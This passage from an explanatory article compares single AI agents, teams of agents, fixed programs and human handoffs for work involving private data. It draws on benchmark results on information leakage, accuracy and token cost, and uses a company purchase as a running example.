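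Zou and colleagues also ran fixed programs without language models. One program sends every slot's cost to the organiser, who picks the time with the lowest cost. It scheduled every meeting with two messages each. This simple program did better than the models with the data split in the same way, so some of the models' failures come from poor coordination. The most private program scheduled only 48.9% of meetings, so withholding data also reduces how many get scheduled.

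### Negotiating with secrets

In *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), three to seven agents negotiate over matters such as funding or admissions, and each knows private facts that affect which deals are possible. They must all accept the same proposal within ten rounds. The benchmark has 200 tasks, each designed to be solvable if every agent knew all the private facts.

| Model | Private facts leaked, no privacy instruction | With instruction | Full agreement, no instruction |
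|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% |

The agents leaked a lot of private information and still rarely reached agreement. Juneja and colleagues also scored the latest proposal by how many of the task's constraints it met, and these scores tended to rise with leakage. Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' two-agent dialogues, the models that shared more of what the task required also shared more of what they should have withheld. But GPT-5 generally had the highest task scores and the lowest leakage on MAGPIE, so a better model can improve both.

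MAGPIE has no run in which one agent holds all the facts, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from secrecy. Its agents also have conflicting interests, whereas the purchase agents all work for the same company.

### The same facts, held by one agent or several

Unlike MAGPIE, *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares one model that has all the facts needed to solve a problem with a group of agents that each hold some of them. For each problem, the researchers identified a small set of facts that together determine the answer and are all necessary to reach it. In the group version, an orchestrator questioned the agents one at a time. In a third version, the agents had to find the facts in contracts, company filings or other source documents.

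Across eight models and 12 collections of problems, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find them in documents lowered it by another 19.9. Weak models account for much of the decline. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by about 9 points on average over the ten legal, finance and medical collections.

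A company deciding whether to separate its agents would start with full documents, though, and not with a list of the facts that matter. TeamGym also tested one agent that read everything. For GPT-5.5, the legal and finance collections with complete results look like this:

| Collection | Problems | Facts only: one agent | Facts only: team | Full documents: one agent | Full documents: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
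| CUAD (contracts) | 30 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| eCFR Casebook (regulations) | 18 | 100% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Multi-LexSum (lawsuits) | 29 | 100% | 93.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| SARA (tax) | 45 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| FinDVer (company filings) | 30 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| FinLongDocQA (company filings) | 30 | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |

With full documents, the team did better than a single agent on company filings and worse on regulations and tax. The collections are small, so a 17-point gap could be chance, but the largest gaps probably aren't. A plausible explanation is that long filings overwhelm a single agent, while tax and regulatory problems depend on applying a rule from one text to a fact from another. The single agent's "facts only" scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at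 least once with all the facts.

How the orchestrator asks for information also affects how well the team does. In finance problems with two Qwen3 models, teams did worse when the orchestrator asked agents specific questions than when each agent spoke in turn about the whole problem. The gap was 17.8 points when the facts were spread evenly and 31.4 when one agent held all but one of them, apparently because a narrow question drew out only part of what that agent knew. In a rerun, the extra loss from concentrating the facts in one agent was 15.5 points. Telling that agent to report on each of its topics, which were listed by name without values, cut the extra loss to 5.9. A named field such as "payment allowed" could help in the same way by prompting the legal agent to report on payment even if nobody asks.

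Short messages were enough on contract and lawsuit problems. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and 256 tokens brought no further gain. Messages from agents with nothing relevant to contribute could lower the success rate. In one set of tax problems, removing those messages raised it from 21.2% to 68.9%. Leaving an agent out of a conversation can therefore improve the work as well as protect the data.

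Splitting evidence among agents greatly reduced accuracy in a test with a much smaller model. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. The evidence they all saw favoured a wrong candidate, while the evidence split among them favoured the right one. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and used 23,604 tokens per problem. A single call with all the evidence was correct 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of the problems. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found the same difficulty in human groups, which talked far more about facts all members knew than about facts only one member knew.

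Agents can give a correct answer even when facts have been lost between them. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split reliable medical and disaster information among agents, then tested both their answers and the shared record they produced. The quality of the record was about 34% lower than with all the information available, but accuracy on the immediate question was only 7% to 12% lower. Similarly, the purchase could end with the right supplier and price but a record that is missing a condition that matters at renewal. A test should therefore check the contents of the status record and contract file, as well as whether the purchase finished.

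### Tokens, time and errors

Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and often take longer. In one of its experiments, agents split into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer roles spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) measured a smaller increase, with 1.56 times the input tokens and 1.90 times the output tokens, and the cost per question doubled to just under two cents. Answers took 1.31 times as long (19.2 seconds instead of 14.7) for 1.70 times as many model calls, because some agents worked in parallel.

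A team of agents can even be faster than a single agent. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of small models answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for a single agent of the same size. The single agent reread its growing history at every step, while the team's prompts stayed short. Separated agents with short handoffs could save time in the same way.

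Whether more agents improve the result depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. These are the average success rates on four of their six benchmarks:

| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best kind of team |
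|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Dividing work among agents improved financial analysis because they could research different sources at once. It hurt planning because each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work added messages without adding knowledge. Software tasks did slightly worse. The paper's main error figures, which show errors amplified 17.2 times in teams without cross-checking and 4.4 times with an orchestrator, come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' records. But the share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

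Some reported gains come from the extra computation alone. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), single agents matched or beat teams with the same budget of reasoning tokens on questions that combine several facts. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, which fits TeamGym's results on company filings. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that teams did no better than a single model in 74% of comparisons where the single model had several attempts or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical of teams to begin with, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field.

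None of these cost comparisons gave the agents different permissions for security, so they measure the price of dividing work but not the benefit of protecting data. A company can weigh the two roughly. Let $\Delta_l$ be the reduction in the chance of a leak, $L_l$ the cost of a leak, $\Delta_e$ the increase in the chance of a working error, $L_e$ the cost of such an error, and $C$ the extra running cost. Separation pays if

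$$\Delta_l L_l > \Delta_e L_e + C.$$

The preferred supplier could gain up to 20,000 euros by learning the ceiling. If separation cuts the chance of this from 5% to 1%, it saves 800 euros per purchase on average. If it also adds a 1% chance of paying too early, at an average loss of 48,000 euros, plus 60 euros for tokens and a manager's time, it costs 540 euros on average and is only narrowly worthwhile. If the "payment allowed" field cuts that chance to 0.1%, the cost falls to 108 euros. These probabilities are invented, but the token bill is unlikely to determine whether separation is worthwhile for a purchase of this size.

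### Four ways to organise the work

One agent that read everything would probably have noticed the payment clause. A single agent may be the best choice for a company that makes a few purchases a year, provided the agent can only save drafts and a person sends every letter. That person might still miss that the ceiling had influenced a harmless-looking request for a two per cent discount. Automatic checks would have to deal with label creep, and a filter strict enough to catch every secret can block most legitimate messages, as the output monitor did in DelegateGuard's tests.

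A fixed program calls a model only for single steps, such as extracting a price from a bid, and ordinary code does the rest. Comparing a bid of 480,000 with the price ceiling takes one line of code, so no model has to see the ceiling. The program also applies every condition written into it. It handles unexpected cases poorly, such as a supplier offering a guarantee from its parent company instead of insurance.

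Separated agents can handle such surprises within their own areas, and each has less to read. However, they need more upkeep, and strong protection against injected instructions can make them less useful, as happened with multi-CaMeL. Anthropic advises dividing work by the context it needs rather than by type of activity, because every handoff between closely connected steps loses information. The purchase divides fairly well this way, since the contract check needs almost nothing from the budget file.

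In a human handoff, a person who is allowed to read both sides' information decides what to pass on, and can notice a condition that no field covers. AWS recommends separate rules for handing work to agents and to people. The choice of agent should depend on the skills the task needs, while a person should take over when confidence is low, the stakes are high or the agent has run out of retries. Without this distinction, people receive too many routine tasks or too few important ones. People are slower, and they can also disclose too much, for instance by forwarding the whole legal report to procurement. They also need the right documents, and the manager who released the early payment saw only an amount and an account.

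| Data sensitivity | Untrusted text | Dependence between steps | Cost of an error | Suitable arrangement | Example from the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much | Any | Low | One agent without private data or payment tools | Researching possible suppliers on the web |
| High, but the same people may read all of it | Little | Tight | Moderate | One agent under strict checks | Drafting the contract from the company's own templates and advice |
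| High, with different readers for different data | Much | Loose enough for a few fields | Moderate to high | Separated agents | Reading bids and checking the contract |
| High | Little, or limited to values that code can check | Predictable | High | Fixed program | Comparing the price with the ceiling, preparing the payment |
| High, with different readers | Much | Tight and unpredictable | High | Human handoff, with agents preparing drafts | Negotiating the liability cap |

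One workflow can use several rows. Both of the finance agent's jobs in the purchase fall in the fixed-program row, so the company could replace the agent with a short program that compares the price, checks "payment allowed" and prepares the transfer. Procurement and legal must read and write free text, so they would remain agents. If the supplier disputes the liability clause, the reply depends on both the supplier's letter and the privileged advice, so a lawyer should write it.
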